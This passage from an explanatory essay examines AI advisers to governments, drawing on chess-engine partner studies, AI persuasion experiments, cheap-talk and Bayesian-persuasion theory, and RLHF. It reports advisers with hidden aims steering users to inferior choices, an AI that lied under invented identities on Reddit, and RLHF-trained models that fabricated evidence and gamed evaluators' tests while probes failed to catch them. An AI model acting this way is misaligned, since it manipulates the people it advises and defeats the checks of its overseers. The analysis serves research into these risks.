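The gains shrank or disappeared when the engine was trained for a partner of about the right strength but had a less accurate model of that partner's mistakes. Hamade and colleagues tested their best tag-team engine with 23 networks, each imitating a particular human player, while the engine used only a generic model of players at about that rating. Its median score was 53%. They also tried a weakened Stockfish as the partner, which had the same overall strength as Maia but a very different style. Engines trained with Maia lost when paired with this version of Stockfish.

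Someone who chose an adviser for Maia by testing these engines at ordinary chess would pick Leela, which was the worse partner. Similarly, the AI that does best on tests of unaided work may not give the advice that most improves a government's decisions. However, the partners in this experiment were all programs, and Hamade and colleagues leave tests with people to future work.

### A little help at the right time

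An adviser can help a great deal by choosing when to speak, even without tailoring its moves. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) studied this as a form of cheating. Two copies of Stockfish, weakened to a rating of 1,500, played each other while a full-strength copy rated 3,190 watched and occasionally chose a move for White. Each average comes from a million games, and the Elo column converts it into the rating lead that would give the same expected score.

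| Help for White | Average score | Equivalent Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.51 | about 10 |
| One move at a random time | 0.512 | 8 |
| Five moves at random times | 0.585 | 60 |
| One move, when the gain passes a fixed threshold | 0.656 | 112 |
| One move, when waiting looks no better | 0.705 | 151 |
| Two moves, when waiting looks no better | 0.822 | 266 |
| Four moves, with a threshold for each | 0.907 | 396 |

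One move by the helper at a random time made almost no difference, but one well-timed move helped more than five random ones. Under the fixed-threshold rule, the helper steps in when its move would raise the expected score by at least about 0.2. Under the more successful rule, the helper compares the gain from stepping in now with the gain it expects from a later opportunity. Both rules base the estimated gain on how the weak player will continue after the helper's move.

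Human players would probably gain less. Keren found that people were worse at turning an advantage into a win than the weakened engine at about the same rating. From positions at move 30 with an expected score of 0.75, the engine went on to average 0.81 and people 0.64. He estimates that one well-timed move would raise a human's score from 0.51 to about 0.63. That gain is still much larger than the roughly two points Narayanan and colleagues found from tailoring the move, although the two studies used different players and comparisons.

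To get advice at the right time, a listener must either know when to ask or let the adviser watch everything and interrupt. AI developers face the same choice when a cheaper model does the work and a stronger one advises it. In Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026), the cheaper model asks for help when it reaches a decision it can't reasonably solve. In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) point out that language models are poor at noticing where their own reasoning fails, so they trained a separate controller to decide when to consult, based on which consultations had led to success in past tasks.

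On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the cheaper model solved 18% of the test tasks alone and 48% with advice and the controller, while the stronger model solved 62% alone. Advice thus closed about two-thirds of the gap between the two models. It closed 44% of the gap on command-line tasks and 81% on simulated customer service. The controller allowed at most four consultations per task and was designed to limit their cost, so the remaining gap doesn't show how much the cheaper model lost by misunderstanding or ignoring advice.

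Advisers can also learn from the mistakes of the particular party they advise. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) describes advisers trained this way for AI agents. On a set of financial tasks, an agent with such an adviser scored higher than the same agent set to high effort, and cost 37% less. This is encouraging for weaker parties that can read detailed instructions and act on them at once. But the results may not apply to a ministry, because officials, unlike AI agents, have reputations to protect and colleagues to persuade.

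### Teaching the listener instead

An adviser can also teach the listener to carry out harder plans. If the city learned to get each step right 90% of the time instead of 80%, the ambitious plan would be worth 59 and would be better advice than the simple one. An adviser that always recommends simple plans may give the listener little chance to improve.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether the world's best chess players could learn ideas from AlphaZero, an engine that had taught itself the game. They searched its internal calculations for patterns, which they called concepts, that distinguished the sequences of moves it preferred from those it rejected. They kept the concepts that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and that seemed more typical of AlphaZero's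 games than of human ones.

The test with the weaker version removed 97.6% of the candidates. Many of these patterns were probably already familiar or useful in only one position, and the student was another version of AlphaZero, not a person, so the figure doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is impossible to teach.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody explained the concepts in words. Together the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's moves and 24 of 51 after. All four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

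This is fairly good evidence that an engine far stronger than any human can teach the best humans something. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept, since they had only four participants and no comparison group. The examples may simply have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves. Answers were also scored by whether they matched AlphaZero's choice, so a player who copied its style would score well even without understanding the reasons for its moves.

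One chess puzzle shows how dangerous it can be to copy only part of a plan. AlphaZero's plan gives up White's queen for a bishop and a knight, which usually loses, but first uses a quiet bishop move to provoke Black into advancing a pawn. The advance exposes Black's king, so White stands better after the sacrifice. If the pawn is still on its original square, the same sacrifice loses, so a player who copied it without the bishop move would do worse than one who had never seen the idea.

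Even experts can see the recommended action and not take it. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, also reports that after the lesson the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose a different one. The researchers suspect that they fell back on more familiar strategies. In a puzzle based on another concept, a grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's move because it let Black keep an extra pawn, although AlphaZero preferred to gain space.

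### What chess leaves out

Chess has a clear goal, and the helpers in these experiments wanted their own side to win, though in other experiments some of a chess player's advisers lie. In politics, people often disagree about which results are good. An adviser that tailors its plan to a government's abilities also has to decide which result to aim for, and a minister may depart from the plan because they want a different result. Models that treat every departure as a lapse would count this as a failure to carry out the advice.

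Large plans also depend on many people, any of whom may fail to do their part. A doctor in Vienna could follow Semmelweis's instructions alone, with a basin of chlorine solution, but at Armero a warning had to pass through several organisations before anyone could leave. A very capable adviser might find plans that need fewer organisations, or offer to do the difficult parts itself. Letting it do those parts would make success more likely, but people would give up some control.

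Carrying out only part of a plan is more dangerous when people can't undo its steps. A country that abandons a reform halfway may have dismantled the old system without finishing the new one, whereas a chess player who mishandles a plan loses only one game. The adviser should therefore prefer plans that leave people in a tolerable position if they stop early, even though such plans will sometimes be worth less than the best plan carried out perfectly. Hamade and colleagues had a similar aim for their chess engines, since a weak partner could take over at any move in the tag-team games.

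Tailoring advice also requires a detailed model of the listener. Narayanan and colleagues had 256 million positions to learn from and still misjudged the strongest players. An adviser has no comparable record for a government facing its first crisis of a certain kind, and it can't repeat the crisis to tune its advice. A superintelligence might predict people well from much less evidence, but a model good enough to foresee their mistakes would also help it manipulate them.

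The listener would also struggle to tell a tailored recommendation from a poor one. If the city hears only about the simple plan, it can't know whether the adviser doubted the city's abilities, missed the better plan or hid it. The adviser could instead describe both plans and say it expects the city to get each step right 80% of the time. The city may not be able to check that the ambitious plan would work, but it can compare the 80% estimate with its record on earlier projects.

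## How well does AI persuade people, and how much better could it get?

When people resist an adviser's recommendation, the adviser can change it or try to change their minds. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgement by deceiving them. For example, an engineer who wants a mayor to build a flood wall could persuade the mayor with the river's real records or manipulate the mayor with forged ones.

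Some cases fall in between. If the engineer shows only the records from the wettest years, every figure is true and the mayor can check it, but the mayor will be misled unless they know that other years are missing. An AI can also influence people without giving them reasons. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* (2026) describes experiments in which over 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty while a biased AI suggested how to continue. Their opinions moved towards the AI's without their noticing, and warning them about the bias did not prevent this.

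### Conspiracy theories, politics and quizzes

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had GPT-4 try to talk people out of a conspiracy theory they believed. Linch (2026) reports in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that belief fell by 20% and that the reduction lasted at least two months. Earlier attempts to reduce such beliefs had been much less successful. But no human persuaders attempted the same task, so the result doesn't show that the AI did better than a patient, well-informed person would have. Costello and other colleagues have since found that AI can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories.

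*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest study of what makes AI persuasive. Nearly 77,000 British participants discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. According to Simon, a conversation moved people's views by around 10 points on a 100-point scale, 41% to 52% more than a single written message. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness more than making it bigger. Telling it to pack its answers with facts also made it more persuasive, but tailoring the answers to the person made little difference.

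The researchers also checked 466,769 factual claims the models made, and found that the methods that raised persuasion tended to lower accuracy. One plausible reason is that a model pushed to make more factual claims runs out of reliable ones. The number of false claims can then grow quickly. If a model goes from 10 claims at 90% accuracy to 20 claims at 80%, the listener hears four false claims instead of one.

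Chatbots told to be truthful can still make inaccurate claims when they try to persuade people. In experiments during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland, chatbots were more effective than video advertisements at changing which candidate people preferred. The researchers had told the chatbots to stay truthful, and *AI chatbots can persuade voters* reports that most of their claims were accurate, but that claims for right-leaning candidates were substantially less accurate than those for left-leaning ones.

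Political opinions can't be scored as right or wrong, so these studies can't show whether people ended up closer to the truth. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used quiz questions instead. Participants chose between two answers while either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade them in a live chat. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others, chosen at random. Participants earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when participants chose the answer they argued for.

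| Persuader argued for | Participants chose that answer: human | Participants chose that answer: Claude |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| The wrong answer | 35.4% | 45.7% |

Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders whether it argued for the right answer or the wrong one, but its advantage was about three times as large for the wrong one. This may be partly because there was less room for improvement on the right answers. Claude's influence also declined over the ten questions, while the human persuaders' influence did not. The researchers think people complied less once they had seen that the AI was unreliable.

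### Debaters, canvassers and fundraisers

The human persuaders in that quiz were ordinary online workers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with much stronger persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a policy, discussed the policy by text for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion on a 100-point scale, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further the AI moved it.

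| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They were then coached for another eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They used more facts after the coaching, but the improvement in their results was not statistically significant. No individual human persuader had a higher estimated effect than the AI's average.

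The AI's advantage came mostly from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. The limit also cut the checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. That result is a correlation between group averages, and slowing the AI down changed other things too, but both results suggest that volume mattered.

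Participants could barely tell when the facts were wrong. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up.

Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable.

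AI can also change what people do. In the last of the 2026 experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude or to canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. Linch objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may be a poor guide to ordinary giving. Signing a petition is a somewhat more realistic test. *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in a study of 14,779 British adults, one conversation with an AI raised the share who signed a real petition from about 21% to about 40%.

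Knowing that the persuader is an AI may not make people harder to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people apparently think an AI's position is fixed, so they see little point in arguing with it. They might argue back more about something they cared about.

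### Advisers with a hidden aim

In all these experiments, the persuader openly argued for a position, but an adviser with a hidden aim can present its advice as being for the listener's benefit. Sabour, Liu and colleagues studied this in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026 as *Human preferences are susceptible to covertly misaligned AI advice*). They gave 233 participants hypothetical decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each decision had four options, one designed to be the best.

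Participants rated the options, talked with an AI adviser and rated them again. One version of the adviser tried to help. Another had secret instructions to promote a particular inferior option, and a third had the same instructions plus a set of established manipulation tactics. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the hidden aim was a score of 100 points if the user preferred the promoted option, 50 if they preferred another inferior one and 0 if they preferred the best.

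The advisers with a hidden aim shifted users' preferences towards inferior options by up to 38 percentage points more than the neutral adviser did in the financial decisions, and by up to 20 points more in the emotional ones. Most users still called them helpful. In the financial decisions, 87% of users called the adviser with only a hidden aim helpful, compared with 79% for the one that also had manipulation tactics and 98% for the neutral one.

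The manipulation tactics did not reliably increase the effect, but they may have made the adviser easier to catch. In the financial decisions, 29% of participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the adviser had the tactics, compared with 13% when it had only the aim. Participants weren't asked about motives, so more of them may have been suspicious. People who look for emotional pressure or flattery could miss a dishonest adviser, because ordinary-sounding advice with a bad goal worked about as well.

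The participants had nothing at stake and might have been more careful with their own money. But in the experiment by Greubel and colleagues, choosing the worse fund cost people money, and a chatbot that promoted it still persuaded many of them to choose it. User satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that an adviser is honest.

### Could AI become far more persuasive than any person?

In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) rates current AI between the professional and the peak human level in laboratory conversations, and between the median person and the median professional in the real world. Linch uses "persuasion" broadly, to include deception, building relationships and starting movements. Superhuman persuasion would mean being clearly better in several respects than people such as Bill Clinton in political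 conversation or Zhou Enlai in diplomacy, but would not require anything like hypnosis. Linch thinks AI is reasonably likely to reach this level in the near future.

Experiments may understate what models can already do. Researchers usually test models that are no longer the newest, and ethics rules prevent them from letting the AI lie freely. Researchers in Zurich did let an AI lie, secretly posting its arguments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The AI invented identities for itself, including a trauma counsellor. It seems to have outperformed about 98% of the forum's users. In an internal OpenAI test on similar material, raters had put the same model at about the 78th percentile, but the two tests measured different things, so the gap doesn't show how much the lying helped.

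Training can probably make AI even more persuasive. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) found that even small models became significantly more persuasive when they were trained in simulated environments and rewarded for success. It is less clear whether these gains carry over to people.

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier doubts that even a superhuman AI would be very persuasive. He argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that if listening to others had usually harmed the listener, people would have evolved to stop listening. Instead they evolved what he calls "open vigilance", a set of habits for checking whether a source is trustworthy and an argument is good. In the confusing modern media environment, people mostly ignore messages that conflict with their beliefs, and he thinks their main error is rejecting good information. Most people who refuse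 vaccines, for instance, have heard the accurate account and dismissed it.

Mercier also argues that people's limited attention restricts how much AI can persuade them. The internet already holds more articles on any subject than anyone will read, so a thousand more would make no difference, and almost nobody would read a superhumanly persuasive book. Simon makes a similar point about the chatbot experiments, in which researchers paid people to talk to the AI. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026) reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with a chatbot. Even if each of those 73 moved by 13 points, the average shift across all 8,000 would be about 0.1 points. Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) finds no evidence of AI persuasion outside experiments, although every campaign and intelligence agency could use it.

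This is a good argument about elections and propaganda, but it offers little reassurance about an adviser. A government that consults a superintelligence is already listening to it and probably trusts it. Mercier said that a brilliant philosopher would persuade far more people by talking to each of them and answering their objections than by writing a book. He doubted that this could work on a large scale, because people don't have the time. But an adviser to a cabinet needs to persuade only a few people, and they have time for the conversation because listening to advice is part of their job.

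The experiments support Mercier in some ways. People moved by modest amounts, mostly went back to their old views, and responded more to facts than to tricks. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, takes this as a sign that AI persuades by the ordinary human means of citing evidence and making arguments, but can do so with many more people. The finding that participants couldn't tell true claims from false ones is harder to reconcile with open vigilance. People may be good at noticing that a claim contradicts what they know, but that doesn't help with claims about which they know nothing. (Mercier gave the interview in 2024, before most of these experiments, and said he didn't know much about language models.)

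The AI may also have little left to gain from making more claims. Its six replies of 294 words, about 1,800 words in total, take most people around seven minutes to read, which is half of the 14-minute conversation. Tripling the number of claims from 12 to 37 added about 4 points. If each further tripling added the same, doubling the AI's total effect from about 14 points to 28 would take roughly 1,500 claims, far more than anyone could read in that time. Large improvements would therefore have to come from something else, such as better arguments, a better understanding of the listener, or a relationship that lasts for months.

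### What evidence would settle the dispute?

Repeating the test at human length and speed with each new generation of models would be useful. In 2026 the AI only tied with coached debaters under these conditions. If later models won by a growing margin, the quality of AI persuasion would be rising beyond the best human level, as Linch expects. If they continued to tie, that would support Mercier's view that persuasion can't get much better than that of the best humans.

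Longer trials would show whether the effects of many conversations add up. Suppose someone has one such conversation a month, and the effect fades by about 17% a month, the constant rate that would reduce 12.9 points to 1.9 over ten months. If every conversation worked as well as the first, the total shift would eventually exceed 70 points. If later conversations only restored what had faded, it would never exceed 13. Nobody knows which is closer. Claude's influence waned during the quiz, which suggests that repetition can make an unreliable persuader less effective. But Claude had misled people on about half the questions, and an adviser that was nearly always right would give them little reason to become more cautious.

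It would also help to measure how strongly people resist advice that is against their interests when they have a lot to lose. Mercier's theory predicts that people will be much harder to persuade then, and that stronger models will make little difference. The existing experiments used small payments or hypothetical choices, so they hardly test this prediction.

Testing Simon's point about attention requires a different kind of evidence. Researchers could offer conversations with an AI to a random half of a population, then measure opinions or votes across the whole population, including people who decline. A small effect would show that AI has limited influence on the public, but AI could still be highly persuasive to the people who consult it.

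### Persuasion and the two errors

More persuasive advisers could make people less likely to ignore good advice. A more persuasive geologist might have convinced Colombian officials to evacuate Armero in time. But persuasion can also lead people to act on mistaken advice. In 1976, President Ford's advisers persuaded him to start a mass vaccination against an epidemic that never came.

The quiz gives a rough idea of this trade-off. People accepted right answers from human persuaders 2.4 times as often as wrong ones, but only 1.9 times as often from Claude. Claude persuaded people more often, but they were worse at telling its good advice from its bad. Compared with the human persuaders, Claude raised people's accuracy by 3.5 percentage points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 10.3 points when it argued for a wrong one. On these figures, people would be better off with the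 more persuasive adviser only if it argued for the right answer more than about 75% of the time. A good adviser should easily exceed that threshold on quiz questions, where all errors are equally bad, but the threshold rises when bad advice can do much more harm than good advice can do good.

AI's influence fades over several months, but this is also less reassuring when the AI is an adviser than when it is used in a political campaign. A voter has until election day to reconsider, while an adviser that wanted one irreversible decision would need to be convincing only until somebody had carried it out. Thiokol's managers, for example, reversed their advice on the Challenger launch in about half an hour.

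People may not become wary of an AI's advice in time. The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a very capable AI would be unlike the salesman people imagine, because believing it would usually be in the listener's interest. The listener would have to notice the occasional piece of wrong advice and care enough to pursue it. Asking the AI to defend that advice could make matters worse. MIT Sloan describes professionals who questioned a language model's analysis and pointed out its inconsistencies. The model responded with precise-looking figures, praise for their judgement and further arguments for its original conclusion.

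## When does a persuasive adviser's word count as evidence?

A convincing case for a plan is evidence that the plan is good only if a bad plan would have been less likely to come with an equally convincing case. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this exact:

odds after hearing the case = odds before × P(convincing case | good plan) / P(convincing case | bad plan).

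Suppose 10% of the plans that reach a government are good. If the adviser can make a convincing case for 90% of good plans and 10% of bad ones, the ratio is 9, and convinced officials should raise their probability that a plan is good from 10% to 50%. If the adviser can make a convincing case for any plan, the ratio is 1, and the probability should stay at 10%, however sure the officials feel.

Officials usually don't know which kind of adviser they have. The table assumes that an honest adviser convinces them of 90% of good plans and 10% of bad ones, and that a dishonest one always convinces them.

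| Chance that the adviser is honest | Chance that the plan is good, after a convincing case |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 99% | 48% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 80% | 27% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 0% | 10% |

Officials who need a 40% chance of success before they act would follow an adviser if they were 99% sure it was honest, but not if they were only 80% sure. In the second case, they would miss good advice if the adviser was in fact honest. They would not have made any mistake in their reasoning, because a dishonest adviser would have sounded the same.

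This applies to the feeling of being convinced, not to arguments the listener can check, such as proofs. Listeners can test whether their conviction is good evidence by asking the adviser to argue the opposite. If both cases are equally convincing, neither should count for much, although a dishonest adviser could make the second case weak on purpose. In the quiz experiment, people accepted Claude's answer 1.9 times as often when it was right as when it was wrong. At that ratio, being convinced would raise the chance that an answer is right from 10% to only about 17%.

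Even if an adviser could make an equally convincing case for every plan, a listener may learn something from which plan it recommends. How much they learn depends on what the adviser wants.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a claim "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener can't verify it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel worked out how much a biased adviser can convey this way. In their best-known example, only the adviser knows the best action for the listener, which is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The adviser wants the listener to choose a number higher than that by a fixed bias b. Each party's loss is the square of the distance between the number chosen and the one it wants.

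Suppose a mayor is setting a flood-defence budget of up to $100 million, and her adviser always wants $5 million more than the right amount (b = 0.05). The adviser can't credibly name an exact figure. If the mayor believed the figure, the adviser would add $5 million to the right amount. If she subtracted $5 million to correct for this, the adviser would add $10 million, and so on.

Broad categories can still be credible, because the adviser can exaggerate only by moving up a whole category, which may raise the budget by more than it wants. At the boundary between two categories, the adviser has to be indifferent between the budgets they lead to. As Jain and Roy (2026) show in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, this makes each category wider than the one below it by 4b. The lowest of N categories then has a width of 1/N − 2b(N − 1), which has to be positive, so N is the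 largest whole number for which

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

For b = 0.05, three categories give 0.6 and four give 1.2, so the adviser can use three. The categories are $0 to $13 million, $13 million to $47 million, and $47 million to $100 million. The mayor spends the midpoint of the category the adviser names, which is about $7 million, $30 million or $73 million. If the right budget is $12 million, the adviser would like the mayor to spend $17 million. That is closer to $7 million than to $30 million, so the adviser truthfully names the lowest category.

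The table gives the mayor's typical (root-mean-square) error for different biases.

| Adviser's bias | Categories | Typical error after advice | Typical error if the adviser sets the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 7 | $6 million | $1 million |
| $5 million | 3 | $13 million | $5 million |
| $12 million | 2 | $19 million | $12 million |
| $25 million | 1 | $29 million | $25 million |

With a bias of $25 million there is only one category, so the adviser might as well say nothing.

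In every row, the mayor would get closer to the right budget by letting the adviser decide, or equivalently by believing whatever figure it named. But this works only while the bias is small. With a bias of $60 million, a mayor who believed everything would typically be off by $60 million, while one who ignored the adviser would typically be off by $29 million. A mayor who keeps the decision gets less information but limits the damage an adviser can do.

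An adviser's bias can also vary with circumstances. In Jain and Roy's example, a regional manager who likes running a large division advises headquarters on how much capacity to build. Good news about demand widens the gap between the capacity she wants and the capacity headquarters wants, so her account of local conditions becomes less credible. If a study fully revealed demand, she could credibly draw five distinctions about local conditions after bad news and none after good news.

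Cheap talk can fail even when both sides want the same thing. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) explains that if the listener ignores every message, the adviser has no reason to make its messages informative, and the listener is then right to ignore them. Cheap talk always fails if, whatever the truth is, the adviser is better off when the listener takes one particular action. In a model of this kind, *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves that further rounds of cheap talk don't help.

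A biased adviser can sometimes still give credible comparisons. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, describes a seller who earns the same from either of two products. Claims that both are excellent would be worthless, but the seller can credibly say which is better. In the example, this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer gains too. Similarly, a government whose adviser always favours doing something could ask it to rank several plans, as long as the adviser doesn't care which one the government picks.

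Current AI models disclose more than this theory predicts. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models the adviser's role and told them the true number, their bias and how they would score. The models mostly reported the true number plus their bias, so a listener who knew the bias could subtract it to get the true number. On a scale where 1 means full disclosure, their messages averaged 0.82 to 0.96 depending on the bias, compared with 0.18 to 0.53 for the most informative outcome the theory allows. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

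People in similar experiments also tend to reveal more than the theory predicts. But the models' openness seems to be a habit rather than a limit on their ability. When the researchers told the reasoning models how many categories the theory allowed, the models named a correct category in 20% to 99% of their messages. A listener who relies on the habit needs a reason to expect it to last in more capable systems.

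### Persuasion without lying

An adviser that must report its evidence truthfully can still choose what evidence to gather. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor designs the investigation, the judge knows the design, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the result in full.

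With no investigation, the judge would acquit everyone, and a perfect one would convict 30%. The best design for the prosecutor always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and does so for three in seven of the innocent. For 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Result points to guilt | Result points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty (30) | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent (70) | 30 | 40 |

When the result points to guilt, the chance of guilt is exactly 50%, so the judge convicts. The prosecutor gets 60 convictions without lying, even though the judge knows that only 30 defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. The judge gains nothing from the investigation, because it leads to 70 correct decisions, the same number as acquitting everyone.

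A government could make a similar mistake by requiring an AI adviser to publish all its test results while letting it choose the tests. A stricter standard of proof would help. If the judge convicted only when guilt was at least 90% likely, the prosecutor could get about 33 convictions, only three of them of innocent people. Having someone else design the investigation would help more, provided that they were really independent. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies official reports that an interested party sometimes dictates in secret. Readers have to allow for that possibility even when a report is genuine.

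### What a weaker listener loses

Both models assume that the listener reasons perfectly and knows what the adviser wants. The judge also knows exactly how the investigation works. Such listeners can't lose on average by listening, because at worst they learn nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that the prosecutor couldn't get this judge to convict more than 60% of defendants by communicating in any other way, including lying.

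These protections disappear when the listener is less capable. A judge who assumed the investigation was reliable would convict whenever it pointed to guilt, so the prosecutor could design one that always pointed to guilt. The judge would then convict all 100 defendants and be right in 30 cases instead of 70.

A wide capability gap also makes it hard to apply Bayes' rule. Officials need to estimate how often the adviser could make a convincing case for a bad plan, but their experience is with human persuaders. If they assumed a rate of 10% when the true rate was 90%, they would give a plan a 50% chance of being good when its real chance was 10%. In *Bayesian persuasion*, Tadepalli raises the more basic problem that the model requires a list of all possible states of the world, which nobody can produce in most real cases. A superintelligence might think of possibilities its listeners had never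 considered, and choose which ones to mention.

The adviser can also misjudge the listener. If the judge secretly required a 51% chance of guilt, the prosecutor's design would produce no convictions. But a superintelligence would probably know more about its listeners than they knew about it.

### How training can bias an adviser

An AI adviser may become biased without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a system's answers. Developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then train the system to give answers that the second model rates highly. If raters can't always tell whether an answer is right, this training rewards answers that look right.

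In an early demonstration, Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small language models to answer questions about long passages or to write programs (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). For the reading questions, they based the rewards on two sets of ratings, one specific to the task and one from general chatbot comparisons. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests. New evaluators then had three minutes to judge each reading answer and ten to judge each program. After training, the models were barely more accurate, but the evaluators approved their answers more often.

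| Task | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate before training | Evaluators' error rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific ratings | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general ratings | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Each reading question had only two possible answers, so after the models were trained, the evaluators in the first row would have done better by tossing a coin. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65%. Suppose, for illustration, that they accepted 80% of right answers throughout. Their approval would then have about doubled the odds that an answer was right before training, but raised them by less than a quarter afterwards. The models had learned to invent supporting evidence or cite it selectively, and to write programs that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed others.

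These were weak models by today's standards, and evaluators with more time would have caught more errors. But training for approval rewards a model of any size for convincing evaluators, even when its answer is wrong. This makes convincing cases for wrong answers more common, so being convinced is weaker evidence that the answer is right.

Current research concentrates on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) cites a 2026 *Nature* paper which found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. According to *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), sycophancy also depends on how people access a model, so test results for one version of a product may not apply to another.

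Unlike the mayor's adviser, a sycophant is biased towards whatever the listener already thinks. Its praise is therefore weak evidence that a plan is good, but its criticism can be strong evidence that the plan is bad. Suppose a system praises 99% of good plans and 80% of bad ones, and half the plans are good. Praise raises the chance that a plan is good from 50% to only 55%, while criticism lowers it to about 5%. Users can reduce the bias by not revealing which answer they favour.

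Developers can't solve the problem by training a system never to give way when a user objects. The user may be right, and a good adviser should change its mind when it hears a good reason. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that attempts to remove sycophancy can damage a system's ability to do this.

### Evidence about the adviser's aims

An adviser's assurance that it is honest is weak evidence, since a dishonest adviser would say the same. Evidence from other sources can help a great deal. In the first table, if officials were 99% sure of the adviser's honesty instead of 80%, their estimate of the chance that a convincing plan was good would rise from 27% to 48%. They might get such evidence from records of how developers trained the system, its behaviour in tests that it can't distinguish from real use, or its internal workings.

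Inspecting a model's internal activity doesn't always reveal that it is misleading people. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a simple detector that reads this activity. The probe had been almost perfect at detecting flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it. But it did no better than chance on models that had learned through approval training to mislead people. One possible reason is that nothing inside these models corresponded to an intention to deceive. If so, officials would need to check whether a model's answers mislead people, as well as whether it intends to deceive them.

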